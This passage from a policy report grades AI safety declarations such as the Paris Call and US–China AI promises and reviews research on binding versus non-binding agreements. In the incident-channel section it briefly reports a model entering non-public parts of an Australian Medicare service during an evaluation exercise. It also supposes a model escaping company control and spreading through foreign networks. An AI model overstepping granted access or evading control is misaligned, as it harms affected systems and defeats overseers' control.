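The clause covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded and run. It also counts "restrictions" as an example of a fail-safe, so a developer could point to something well short of an off switch. Its main weakness is that developers promise to have a mechanism but don't say when they would use it. Any company that runs a model on its own servers can presumably turn them off already, so a fairly precise promise may require very little. Abbott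 and colleagues illustrated this gap between precision and stringency with speed limits.

**Outside evaluation.** The wording here is much looser. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The developer presumably judges what is appropriate. The reference to existing practices matters most, because a company could argue that it owes outsiders no more access than it already gives them. A developer that refused all outside evaluation would look bad, but it could claim that its model's risks did not justify one, and critics could not use the text to prove otherwise.

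An earlier clause on the same subject is firmer. In it, all the signatories commit to compliance with safety standards "with credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", without the qualifier "where appropriate". The text therefore leaves unclear whether outside evaluation is required. A company would cite the clause written specifically for developers to argue that it is optional, while a critic would cite the general clause to argue that it is required. Lawyers commonly prefer a specific provision to a general one, which favors the company's reading, but the ambiguity is a good reason to keep the grade low.

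**National standards.** The toughest-sounding commitment in the Paris Call is to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but it covers only standards that national authorities have set or recognised. The clause therefore requires nothing in a country without such standards, but it deserves at least a moderate grade in a country with detailed rules for frontier models, because a reader can check a company's conduct against them.

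Where the standards are already law, the clause also adds little, since companies have to obey the law anyway. It could add more where an authority has recognised a voluntary standard, because the signatories have then promised to treat an optional standard as required. But it's unclear which countries' authorities count. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American companies, and the United States did not sign. The companies could read the clause as covering the standards of their home country, or of every country where they sell their models.

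This clause is also why the Paris Call scores low on delegation despite its references to oversight. A national authority that supervises companies on its own territory gets its power from one state. The independent evaluators are unnamed, and the signatories have given them no joint mandate. Governments mention an existing network of national testing bodies, but they only recognise the role it "can play" in making results easier to compare. Someone who gives more weight to that network, or to the planned repository, might grade delegation as moderate, which would be fair if the signatories assigned somebody to run the repository.

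In the third part of the Paris Call, on sharing information about serious incidents, policymakers, researchers and developers "are committed to" reporting and early warning systems. The wording that follows is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements, and of looking into "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" and how much it should cover. They agree that exploring a mechanism would be valuable but don't promise to do it, so they would break no promise if they never did.

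The governments' best promise, which has attracted less attention, is to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. An outsider could check whether each of the nine countries has such a channel. Some already have general whistleblower laws, which may cover part of the promise, and the others have no deadline to act. Even so, a government could not easily justify having no channel at all.

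Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both the September appeal and the November text. Their leaders wanted mandatory testing in September but accepted outside evaluation where appropriate in November. They also went from raising the possibility of an international oversight body to acknowledging the value of exploring whether a mechanism would help. The likeliest explanation is that companies had to agree to the November wording, whereas in September the leaders were making demands of them. In exchange, the governments got promises from some of the firms that build frontier models, which the September appeal could not provide.

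### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

CeSIA thinks it does, as Stanciuc reported the day after the meeting. Stanciuc also noted that there were no shared risk limits. CeSIA has campaigned for such limits, and the campaign press release names it as an organiser of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

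The Paris Call falls short of that standard. It does not specify an unacceptable level of risk, an event that would oblige a developer to use its shutdown mechanism, or a penalty. In *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Scott (2026) finds it unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, or how much they can achieve without the two countries that lead in AI.

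The missing limits are a more serious problem than the lack of enforcement, which is a weak criticism on its own because it applies to every text in the table. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries aimed to work out thresholds for severe risk. Thirty months later, a smaller and more willing group of governments, with several leading developers beside them, signed a text with no thresholds and no plan to write any.

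No signatory appears to have answered CeSIA directly. Macron gave a more favourable account in a post on the day of the meeting, writing that everyone had made commitments on three priorities, the first of which was better independent and public evaluation of the risks of the most advanced models. That is stronger than the clause the developers signed. "Everyone" is also too broad, since some participants, including Bessent's government, did not sign.

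### The military texts

None of the civilian texts deals with weapons in any detail, and the Council of Europe's convention does not cover military AI at all. Governments have discussed military AI in separate declarations.

The most precise of these is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The United States launched it in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November with other countries' support. Under the declaration, endorsing states "will" implement a list of measures when they develop or use military AI. For example, they should test systems rigorously throughout their working life, have senior officials oversee the uses with the gravest consequences, and be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The deactivation measure is comparable to the shutdown clause in the Paris Call, but it is better drafted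 in that it describes when the mechanism would be needed.

The declaration gets a moderate grade for precision because a state that sent an AI weapon into combat with no testing would clearly have broken its commitment. A low grade could also be defended, since words such as "appropriate" let each military decide how much testing is enough. Even a flagrant breach might never be discovered, because armed forces rarely publish their test results and the declaration gives no outside body the right to see them.

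The REAIM summits began with broader support and have lost much of it. In The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed Blueprint for Action, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China were not among them.

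A change in United States politics seems to explain the decline better than the wording of the A Coruña principles, which is still general. Signatories affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, favour clear chains of command, and would share information about national oversight only where this is consistent with national security. A government could sign the principles without changing any of its programmes. The United States had also accepted firmer language in its own Political Declaration.

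These documents have not consistently included a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. The first American draft, in February 2023, included a line on keeping humans in control of decisions about using them, but the version that other states endorsed in November 2023 did not. The line was restored in the Blueprint of September 2024. China declined to endorse the Blueprint, but two months later Xi Jinping agreed to much the same principle in a meeting with Joe Biden.

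## What have the United States and China promised each other about AI?

The United States and China have affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They have also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents. An American minister has described a further agreement, on AI in military decisions, but China's account of the meeting does not mention it. Each time, the two governments issued separate accounts instead of a joint statement.

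The table grades these promises on the scale used above for multilateral declarations. Every promise scores low on delegation because it involves only the two governments.

| Promise | Written record | Verb | Date | Obligation, precision, delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024: human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Matching accounts | Affirm the need | None | Low, low, low |
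| Washington, September 2026: next exchange in the AI dialogue | Nearly matching accounts | Will | November 2026 | Low, moderate, low |
| Washington, September 2026: channel for AI incidents | Nearly matching accounts | Agree to establish | None | Low, low, low |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: AI always under human control | Chinese account | Should | None | Low, low, low |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: humans involved in military decisions | No agreed text | Unknown | Unknown | Low, impossible to grade, low |

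### Nuclear weapons, November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed a need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in a Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The official Chinese summary includes the same promise, but the two governments never signed a common text.

Precision is graded low, as it was for the REAIM Blueprint, because affirming a need only states a view. A more generous reader could treat the Lima wording as a promise and grade it moderate, since a system that launched missiles with no human decision would plainly break it. But in likelier uses of AI, software could interpret the radar data, rank the options and recommend a strike to a president with a few minutes to decide. The Lima wording would allow this because a human would still make the decision.

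The statement probably didn't change American conduct. This looks like a selection effect, because the US government promised what it was already doing. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that neither country had been about to hand its nuclear weapons over to AI (The Star, *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024). A month before the statement, a White House memorandum prohibited using AI to get around the existing launch procedures, according to GZERO Media.

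China changed its public position. It had resisted making such a declaration, and for months had reportedly been unwilling to discuss nuclear arms at all. Outsiders can't tell whether the Chinese military also changed any of its plans, because nuclear command systems are secret and neither country gave the other a right to inspect them.

### The dialogue and the incident channel, September 2026

Biden and Xi agreed on AI talks in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no second round. Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes plans for the first AI dialogue under the Trump administration. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports an announcement by China's commerce ministry that officials held this dialogue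 during trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit, so the talks had already begun when the leaders promised them.

The White House published its account of the visit late on 25 September as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council and state news agency published a list of eight items on 26 September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is in the seventh item. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both texts.

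| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel | The same |
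| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Who runs the channel | Not specified | Not specified |
| Time allowed for a reply | Not specified | Not specified |

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, in the White House's account, the two sides agreed to use "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, which suggests that even a point the White House listed as agreed was left out of the other side's version. The name could also cause a dispute if a Chinese official took "super intelligence" in its older sense, a system far more capable than any human, and concluded that the arrangement did not cover ordinary models.

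The difference between "by" and "in" November is easier to test. An October meeting would have satisfied the White House's wording but not the Chinese one. A November meeting would have satisfied the Chinese wording and probably the American one, though a strict reader might take "by November" to mean before the month began. A December meeting would be late under both. The clause gets a moderate grade for precision because it includes this date.

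The channel has no date. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), an Axios report, leaves unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. For example, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. Neither text makes clear whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing about that incident.

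It is also unclear who would make the call. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did much of the preparation, but the Treasury doesn't test AI models. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices that could contribute, including the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, and finds that none is clearly responsible for reducing AI risks with China. It describes a similar problem in China. An American company would probably know about an incident in its own laboratory before any of the nine American bodies did.

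The Chinese negotiators seem to have known that the deal was unfinished. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in early October that people on the Chinese side had been very short of time and had left specific problems for the November session. The commentary, Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the China-US AI dialogue discuss in November?"), lists the questions to settle: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. If the deal had answered these questions, the promise could have been graded moderate or even high for precision.

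China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also reported an agreement that is not among the eight items on his government's list. In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he says the two presidents agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". This might be a fair summary of the conversation, but an American official could honestly deny having made such a promise.

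### Did the dialogue meet, and does the channel exist?

The dialogue appears not to have met on schedule. On 8 October a reporter asked when it would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry referred the question to "the competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. By 17 November the governments had still not announced a day, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month.

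Neither government seems to have announced by 5 December that a meeting had taken place. Officials may have met privately, as they did in September, when the public learned of the session only afterwards. Either government could also argue that the presidents' conversation about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November counted as the exchange. Caixin's caption casts doubt on this because it appeared five days after that conversation and presented the dialogue as still to come.

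The channel was not ready in November either. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, paraphrases Bessent as telling the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries "are establishing" a direct way to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. Nothing since then indicates that anyone has opened it. The delay breaks no promise, because the September texts set no deadline.

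### What did the presidents agree in Shenzhen?

In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Xinhua reports neither call as a joint one. The only thing it says the two men agreed to prepare is an action plan for the whole relationship, and it does not mention military decisions.

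Bessent gave the military account on CNBC the next day. Reuters quoted him in a story that ran as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in three ways:

- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

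The three versions promise different things. If an air defence battery shot down a swarm of drones without an officer approving the shots, that would break the first version. It might break the second, depending on what counts as major. It would not break the third if a human had ordered the operation and switched the battery on. All three are weaker than the Lima wording in one respect, because a human can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

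A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) observed that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that the same meeting produced a deal on minimum guardrails for AI safety but does not name any of them.

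A promise with no agreed text can still affect what governments do. Each president can order his own armed forces to follow it. American diplomats can raise it at the next meeting, which Bessent expected in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their Chinese counterparts would find it awkward to reject human involvement outright. If Trump and Xi did reach a real understanding, both know what they meant, at least for now.

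The oral promise can't do much beyond that. If the two governments disagree about what was said, they have no written text to check, and the promise passed through two languages and two interpreters. Staff officers can't turn a television interview into rules for a weapons programme without choosing one of Bessent's three versions. The next president may never learn exactly what the last one agreed to. China can also let the promise lapse with little damage to its reputation, because its own account of the meeting leaves it out. The statement from Lima is weak, but the only one of these problems it shares is ambiguous wording.

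### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The closest precedent comes from an earlier state visit. On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage. The pledge was not a treaty, so it was only weakly binding. It was at least moderately precise, because it separated theft for commercial gain from ordinary spying, which both countries meant to continue. Its weakness was that this distinction depended on intent, so a government caught with a stolen aircraft design could claim that it wanted the design for its air force.

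The text was also much more specific about follow-up than the one from 2026. It set up a dialogue on cybercrime, named the US Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security as co-chairs on the American side, and listed the Chinese ministries that would take part. It included a hotline for problems with requests for help. The two sides were to meet by the end of 2015 and twice a year after that, and officials held the first meeting in Washington at the start of December.

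In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China. Their known intrusions into company networks fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. If the pledge caused this, it would be among the most successful non-binding promises in computer security.

The timing makes that hard to believe in full. FireEye dated the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge. Several other causes fit the dates at least as well:

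- American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, which showed that Washington could identify individuals.
- Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, so officers who had been hacking for private profit had more to fear.
- The Obama administration had let it be known, weeks before the visit, that it was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies.
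- The hackers may have become more careful, since FireEye could only count the intrusions that it or others detected.

The sanctions are the most interesting of these because they are hard to separate from the pledge. China may have signed to avoid them, in which case the threat accounts for most of the pledge's effect and the text specified what China had to do. The text would still have helped, since a threat works better when the other side knows which conduct will trigger it. But the same words probably would not have had the same effect without the threat of sanctions.

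The improvement didn't last. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a hacking campaign against technology companies and their customers, and linked the campaign to China's Ministry of State Security. The deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, called the conduct a violation of the 2015 commitment. China denied the charges. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less to gain from good behaviour. The written pledge still helped the Americans make their accusation, because Rosenstein could point to what Xi had promised. An official who wanted to accuse China of breaking the Shenzhen understanding could cite only Bessent's interview.

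The AI promises of 2026 also have no such threat behind them. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, but Bessent did not link the restrictions to military AI. He presented the agreement as unaffected by competition between the countries. China therefore faces no particular reward or penalty for keeping or breaking its word.

### Crisis channels and unanswered calls

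The incident channel is better compared to a hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up theirs in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, during which urgent messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. The memorandum specified the cable route and equipment for a teletype link, and it made each government responsible for getting messages promptly to its leader. Operators tested the line every hour. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the two leaders exchanged about 20 messages over it. In one, Lyndon Johnson explained that American aircraft were heading towards a damaged US ship, so that Moscow would not mistake them for an attack.

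A 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. People could still argue about what counted as "unexplained", but an officer on duty would have known roughly when to report an incident. The AI channel between the United States and China has no equivalent criteria. Christopher LaRoche warns, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

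China and the United States have had plenty of channels for talking to each other, but China has repeatedly declined to use them in crises. The two presidents agreed on a direct line in 1998. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Jiang Zemin would not take Bill Clinton's call for several days. When a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, complained in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room.

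Further agreements did not make communication between the two militaries reliable. In 2014 the two countries agreed to notify each other of major military activities such as exercises (U.S. Pacific Command, *US, China Agree on Military Protocols*, 2014). In 2017 their top generals signed another agreement, which American officials intended for communication in crises (Garamone, *U.S., Chinese Military Leaders Sign Agreement to Increase Communication*). Yet in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

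China may leave crisis calls unanswered partly because its officials are unlikely to speak for the government before the top leadership has settled its position, which takes time. Policy is also part of the reason. American officials report that their Chinese counterparts have compared crisis channels to seat belts for speeding drivers. On this view, a hotline makes it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, and Beijing would prefer that they stayed away. China has also cut off talks in protest, as it did with several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022.

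Better text may not explain why the Soviet line worked. The 1963 and 1971 agreements were legally binding as well as more detailed, and both governments had just been badly frightened. They wanted to talk, so they might have answered even on a line with a much vaguer mandate.

AI incidents could be easier than military ones in this respect. If a model escaped from a company's control and began spreading through foreign networks, both governments might want help quickly, and neither would have to back down over Taiwan to ask for it. But the government that called would often be admitting a failure at one of its own leading companies, possibly while the other was looking for an excuse to blame it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also in EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information.

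Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing should make a habit of talking before they need to. Washington and Moscow had such a habit, testing their hotline every hour. For the AI channel, a monthly test message between two named offices would be a modest start and would show each government whether anyone answers.

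## Does it matter whether a promise is legally binding?

The Soviet-American hotline and the AI channel between Washington and Beijing differ in too many ways for a comparison to show the effect of legal form. Political scientists have tried to measure that effect in fields with longer records, mainly money, human rights and the environment.

### The case for binding form

Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* (2015), an essay by the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky, gives five reasons why governments might keep a treaty better than a declaration:

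- Most states have to ratify a treaty, usually with the legislature's approval, so joining one shows wider support at home than a leader's signature does.
- Officials who feel a legal duty may comply even if nobody would punish them for failing.
- Other governments judge a breach of law more harshly, so the offender's reputation suffers more.
- Treaties have more effect on bureaucratic routine, and campaigners can organise around them.
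- Courts can apply a treaty, at least in principle.

Bodansky's best evidence is that governments take more care over treaties than over declarations, which would be irrational if the form made no difference. On the last day of the 2015 Paris climate talks, for example, American negotiators noticed that the final draft used "shall" instead of the "should" they had expected in the clause on rich countries setting economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. They refused to accept it, and the organisers changed the word as a technical correction.

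The Americans clearly cared about the word "shall", but they may not have expected it to cut any emissions. A binding target would probably have needed the Senate's consent, which the Obama administration had little hope of getting. They may have worried more about the difficulty of joining than about the consequences of breaking the promise later.

The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but its most important promises are not binding. Each country must submit a national target and report on its progress, but it doesn't have to achieve the target. Bodansky notes that many states strongly opposed such an obligation. These terms attracted many members, with 175 countries signing on the first day, but the targets were weak. Climate Action Tracker, a research project, estimated that even if every country met the target it had submitted by December 2015, the world would warm by 2.4 to 2.7 degrees, compared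 with the treaty's goal of well below 2 degrees. Obama joined without a Senate vote, so the agreement never had the domestic support that ratification is supposed to show, and the United States has since left it twice.

In the Carnegie essay, Bodansky argues that the effect of an agreement depends on how ambitious it is, how many states join and how well they comply. Making an agreement binding could improve compliance but still make it less effective overall, if states stay out or promise less as a result. The United States stayed out of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol partly because its emission targets were binding. Arguably, far more countries made pledges under the 2009 Copenhagen Accord than would have if the pledges had been binding. But a binding agreement could also raise ambition, since a state may promise more if it trusts the others to keep their word.

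Participation differs similarly in AI diplomacy, where the New Delhi declaration has 86 countries and the Council of Europe's convention has one ratification.

### Why governments might want a weaker promise

Governments often negotiate an agreement and then declare it non-binding, which large companies seldom do with a final contract. Guzman and Meyer find this puzzling, because they accept that states are more likely to keep a binding promise. Their main explanation is that breaches of international law are wasteful. A company that breaks a contract usually pays damages to the other side, but when a state breaks a treaty, it loses some of its reputation and nobody else gains what it has lost. Retaliation also hurts both sides. Making an agreement binding therefore prevents some breaches but makes the remaining ones more harmful to the states involved.

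An invented example shows how this can favour a declaration. Suppose each breach does 20 units of net harm, and the fallout adds another 2 if the promise was a declaration, or 10 if it was a treaty. If states would break the declaration 30% of the time, the expected loss is 0.30 × 22 = 6.6. A treaty that reduced breaches to 20% would lower the loss to 0.20 × 30 = 6.0, so it would be better than the declaration. But if the treaty reduced breaches only to 25%, the loss would be 0.25 × 30 = 7.5, and the declaration would be better.

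Guzman and Meyer also suggest that states use soft law when they expect the rules to go out of date. A leading state can then depart from an old rule in the hope that others follow, and it loses less by doing so than if the rule were law. The drawback is that a state that simply wants to cheat also loses less. This explanation seems to fit frontier AI quite well, since a testing rule written for the models of 2023 would probably need changing by now.

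### Do governments only promise what is easy?

By the mid-1990s, a group of scholars had concluded that states generally keep their treaties and that enforcement plays little part in this. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but thought it proved very little, because states may be complying with treaties that require little of them. They compared judging treaties by compliance to judging a school orchestra by its wrong notes. An orchestra that rehearses less can still make few mistakes if it plays easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

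Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how much it would change states' behaviour, compared with how they would have acted anyway, if they all complied.

Their model has two countries that each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods. Both would gain from lower tariffs, but each would gain more by cheating while the other complied. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, so the punishment has to grow too. In their example, two rounds of retaliation are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37%. If states stuck to small cuts, there would be high compliance and little enforcement, which is what the other scholars had found.

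SALT II, the 1979 deal between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles and bombers, never became binding. President Carter gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, yet both governments observed the limits for several years, as Guzman and Meyer recount. The generous limits weaken this as evidence that non-binding promises work. According to Downs and colleagues, they left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%.

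Downs and colleagues make the same criticism of the Montreal Protocol, because most of the cuts in ozone-depleting emissions came before its ratification. This example is less convincing, since governments and companies may have cut early because they knew a treaty was coming, and from 1990 the parties tightened the protocol until it required a complete phase-out of the main chemicals.

Some treaties from the end of the Cold War are also hard to reconcile with the argument. One eliminated a whole class of missiles but had no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the Soviet Union's earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. They may be right, but then it is very hard to prove whether any treaty was deep or shallow, because that depends on a guess about what would have happened without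 it.

The criticism applies to declarations as much as to treaties. The shutdown clause in the Paris Call, for example, is probably shallow in this sense.

### The dispute over an IMF rule

The most closely argued case concerns a currency rule. Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. An importer with a bill in dollars, for example, must be able to get the dollars to pay it. Members decide whether and when to accept the rule. Acceptance is permanent and legally binding, although the Fund rarely punishes a breach.

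Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, analysed an average of about 20 years of data for each of 133 countries. After adjusting for economic pressures such as trade shocks and slow growth, Simmons estimated that a country not bound by the rule had an 87% chance of restricting payments in a given year, compared with 69% for a similar country that was bound by it. The effect was strongest two years after a country had lifted its last restrictions, at about 27 percentage points, and had almost disappeared by the sixth year. Simmons attributes this to reputation. Investors doubt a government that has only just opened its economy, so the government has a strong reason to keep its word.

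Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data and found that much of the change came before countries signed. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, starting about four years before they signed. The Fund's staff generally urged a country to accept the rule only after it had removed most of its restrictions. Signing may therefore have screened for governments already committed to open payments more than it constrained them.

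Adjusting for economic conditions can't fully solve this problem, because nobody can directly observe how committed a government is. Von Stein tried to detect commitment indirectly, using one equation to predict which countries sign and two more to predict restrictions, one for signatories and one for non-signatories. Among signatories, countries that were more willing to sign than their circumstances predicted were also less likely to restrict payments than expected. The correlation was −0.53, which suggests that something unmeasured drove both decisions. Once von Stein allowed for this, the legal commitment reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing after that.

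Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a demanding treaty can both attract governments that intend to keep it and give them a reason to keep it when conditions get worse. If a government reformed early because it planned to sign, they would count the reform as an effect of the treaty.

Simmons and Hopkins also found a technical fault in von Stein's model. It included a variable that equalled one only for countries that had already signed, and this kind of model cannot produce reliable estimates when a variable predicts the outcome perfectly. When they reran the model without correcting for hidden selection, the first-year effect rose only from about 10 points to 14. Most of the gap between the two earlier studies therefore came from other choices, such as how to adjust for the time since the last restriction.

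Simmons and Hopkins then used matching. They took 66 six-year periods in which a country signed in the fifth year, and looked for similar periods in which the country did not sign. Matched periods had the same average record of restrictions over the first four years, and similar levels of wealth, trade and openness to foreign capital. Between 42 and 47 of the 66 had a good match, depending on how the researchers filled gaps in the data.

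| Analysis | Reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|
| Raw comparison, with no adjustments | 50 points (76% outside the rule, 26% under it) |
| Simmons | 18 points overall, 27 at the peak |
| Von Stein | 13 points in the first year after lifting restrictions, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matching | 24 points in the year after signing (95% interval: 4 to 43) |

The reply does not resolve von Stein's main concern, because matching can only balance measured factors. But even von Stein found an effect in the first year. The rule probably constrained governments for a short time, by somewhere between 10 and 25 points, and the raw comparison overstates its effect at least twofold.

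However, none of these estimates isolates the effect of legal form, because they compare governments that made a binding promise with governments that made none. A public but non-binding pledge to keep payments open might have produced some of the same effect. The setting also favoured compliance, since the Fund publishes data on each country's restrictions and investors can take their money elsewhere. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) pooled studies of many treaties and likewise found the clearest benefits in trade and finance.

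### Human rights treaties

Investors don't usually leave a country because it tortures prisoners, so human rights treaties are a harder test of whether binding promises matter. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They estimated how repression varied with the number of core United Nations human rights treaties, out of six, that a state had ratified, after allowing for its past repression, wealth, trade, population and democracy. They found that governments often ratified for show, and that repression sometimes got worse afterwards. Guatemala had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme level in 1994 and 1995.

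The human rights treaties have committees that collect information but can't penalise anyone. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that ratification can even protect an abusive government by giving it legitimacy and making it harder for outsiders to press for more. *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, by Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer, examines why states with very bad records ratify about as often as states with good ones. Under the IMF rule, the Fund's staff kept most unready governments from signing, whereas a government that has no intention of changing can still join a human rights treaty.

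Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui did find that states whose citizens and groups belonged to more international non-governmental organisations tended to repress less. The treaties helped because campaigners could use the principles in them to embarrass a government, whether or not it had ratified them.

The negative findings about ratification may partly reflect a problem with the data. Christopher Fariss (2018) argues that human rights monitors have become stricter over time, so the same conduct would get a worse score in 1999 than in 1976. After adjusting for this, Fariss found that ratification is associated with better treatment. The evidence that ratification makes things worse is therefore weak, though ratification alone still looks like a poor guide to what a government will do.

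### When declarations did more than treaties

Some of the best evidence that non-binding promises can work comes from environmental policy. In the case studies in *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments*, edited by David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff (1998), declarations sometimes achieved more than treaties on the same problem.

The states around the North Sea had had binding conventions on pollution since the early 1970s, but had agreed on few demanding measures under them. In 1987 their ministers met in London and declared that they would cut certain flows of nutrients and dangerous substances into the sea by about half between 1985 and 1995. The declaration wasn't a treaty, but several governments tightened their national rules after it. Most of the states roughly met the target for phosphorus, but most missed it for nitrogen.

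A year later, European governments adopted a binding protocol that froze emissions of nitrogen oxides, which cause acid rain, at their 1987 level. Twelve of them also signed a non-binding declaration promising cuts of about 30% by 1998. Norway, one of the twelve, missed the target. But a government that promises a 30% cut and achieves 10% still reduces pollution more than one that only keeps a promise to freeze emissions.

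Victor and his co-editors attribute this to uncertainty. Officials who aren't sure they can deliver a cut will insist on a cautious number in a treaty but may accept a clear and ambitious one in a declaration. Raustiala's *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) describes a wider trade-off among legal form, the depth of the promise and the strength of the review. Governments often insist on a treaty and then weaken its content or its monitoring to make the legal commitment acceptable.

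Other factors helped the North Sea declaration, though. Ministers met again every few years to review progress, algal blooms and dying seals alarmed the public, and governments later turned some of the promises into binding decisions. Bodansky likewise attributes the success of the Helsinki Final Act to its regular review conferences, which drew attention to abuses in the Soviet bloc and gave local activists a reason to organise. These cases show that a promise can work without being binding, but they can't show that its non-binding status was the reason it worked.

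### Do voters mind a broken promise?

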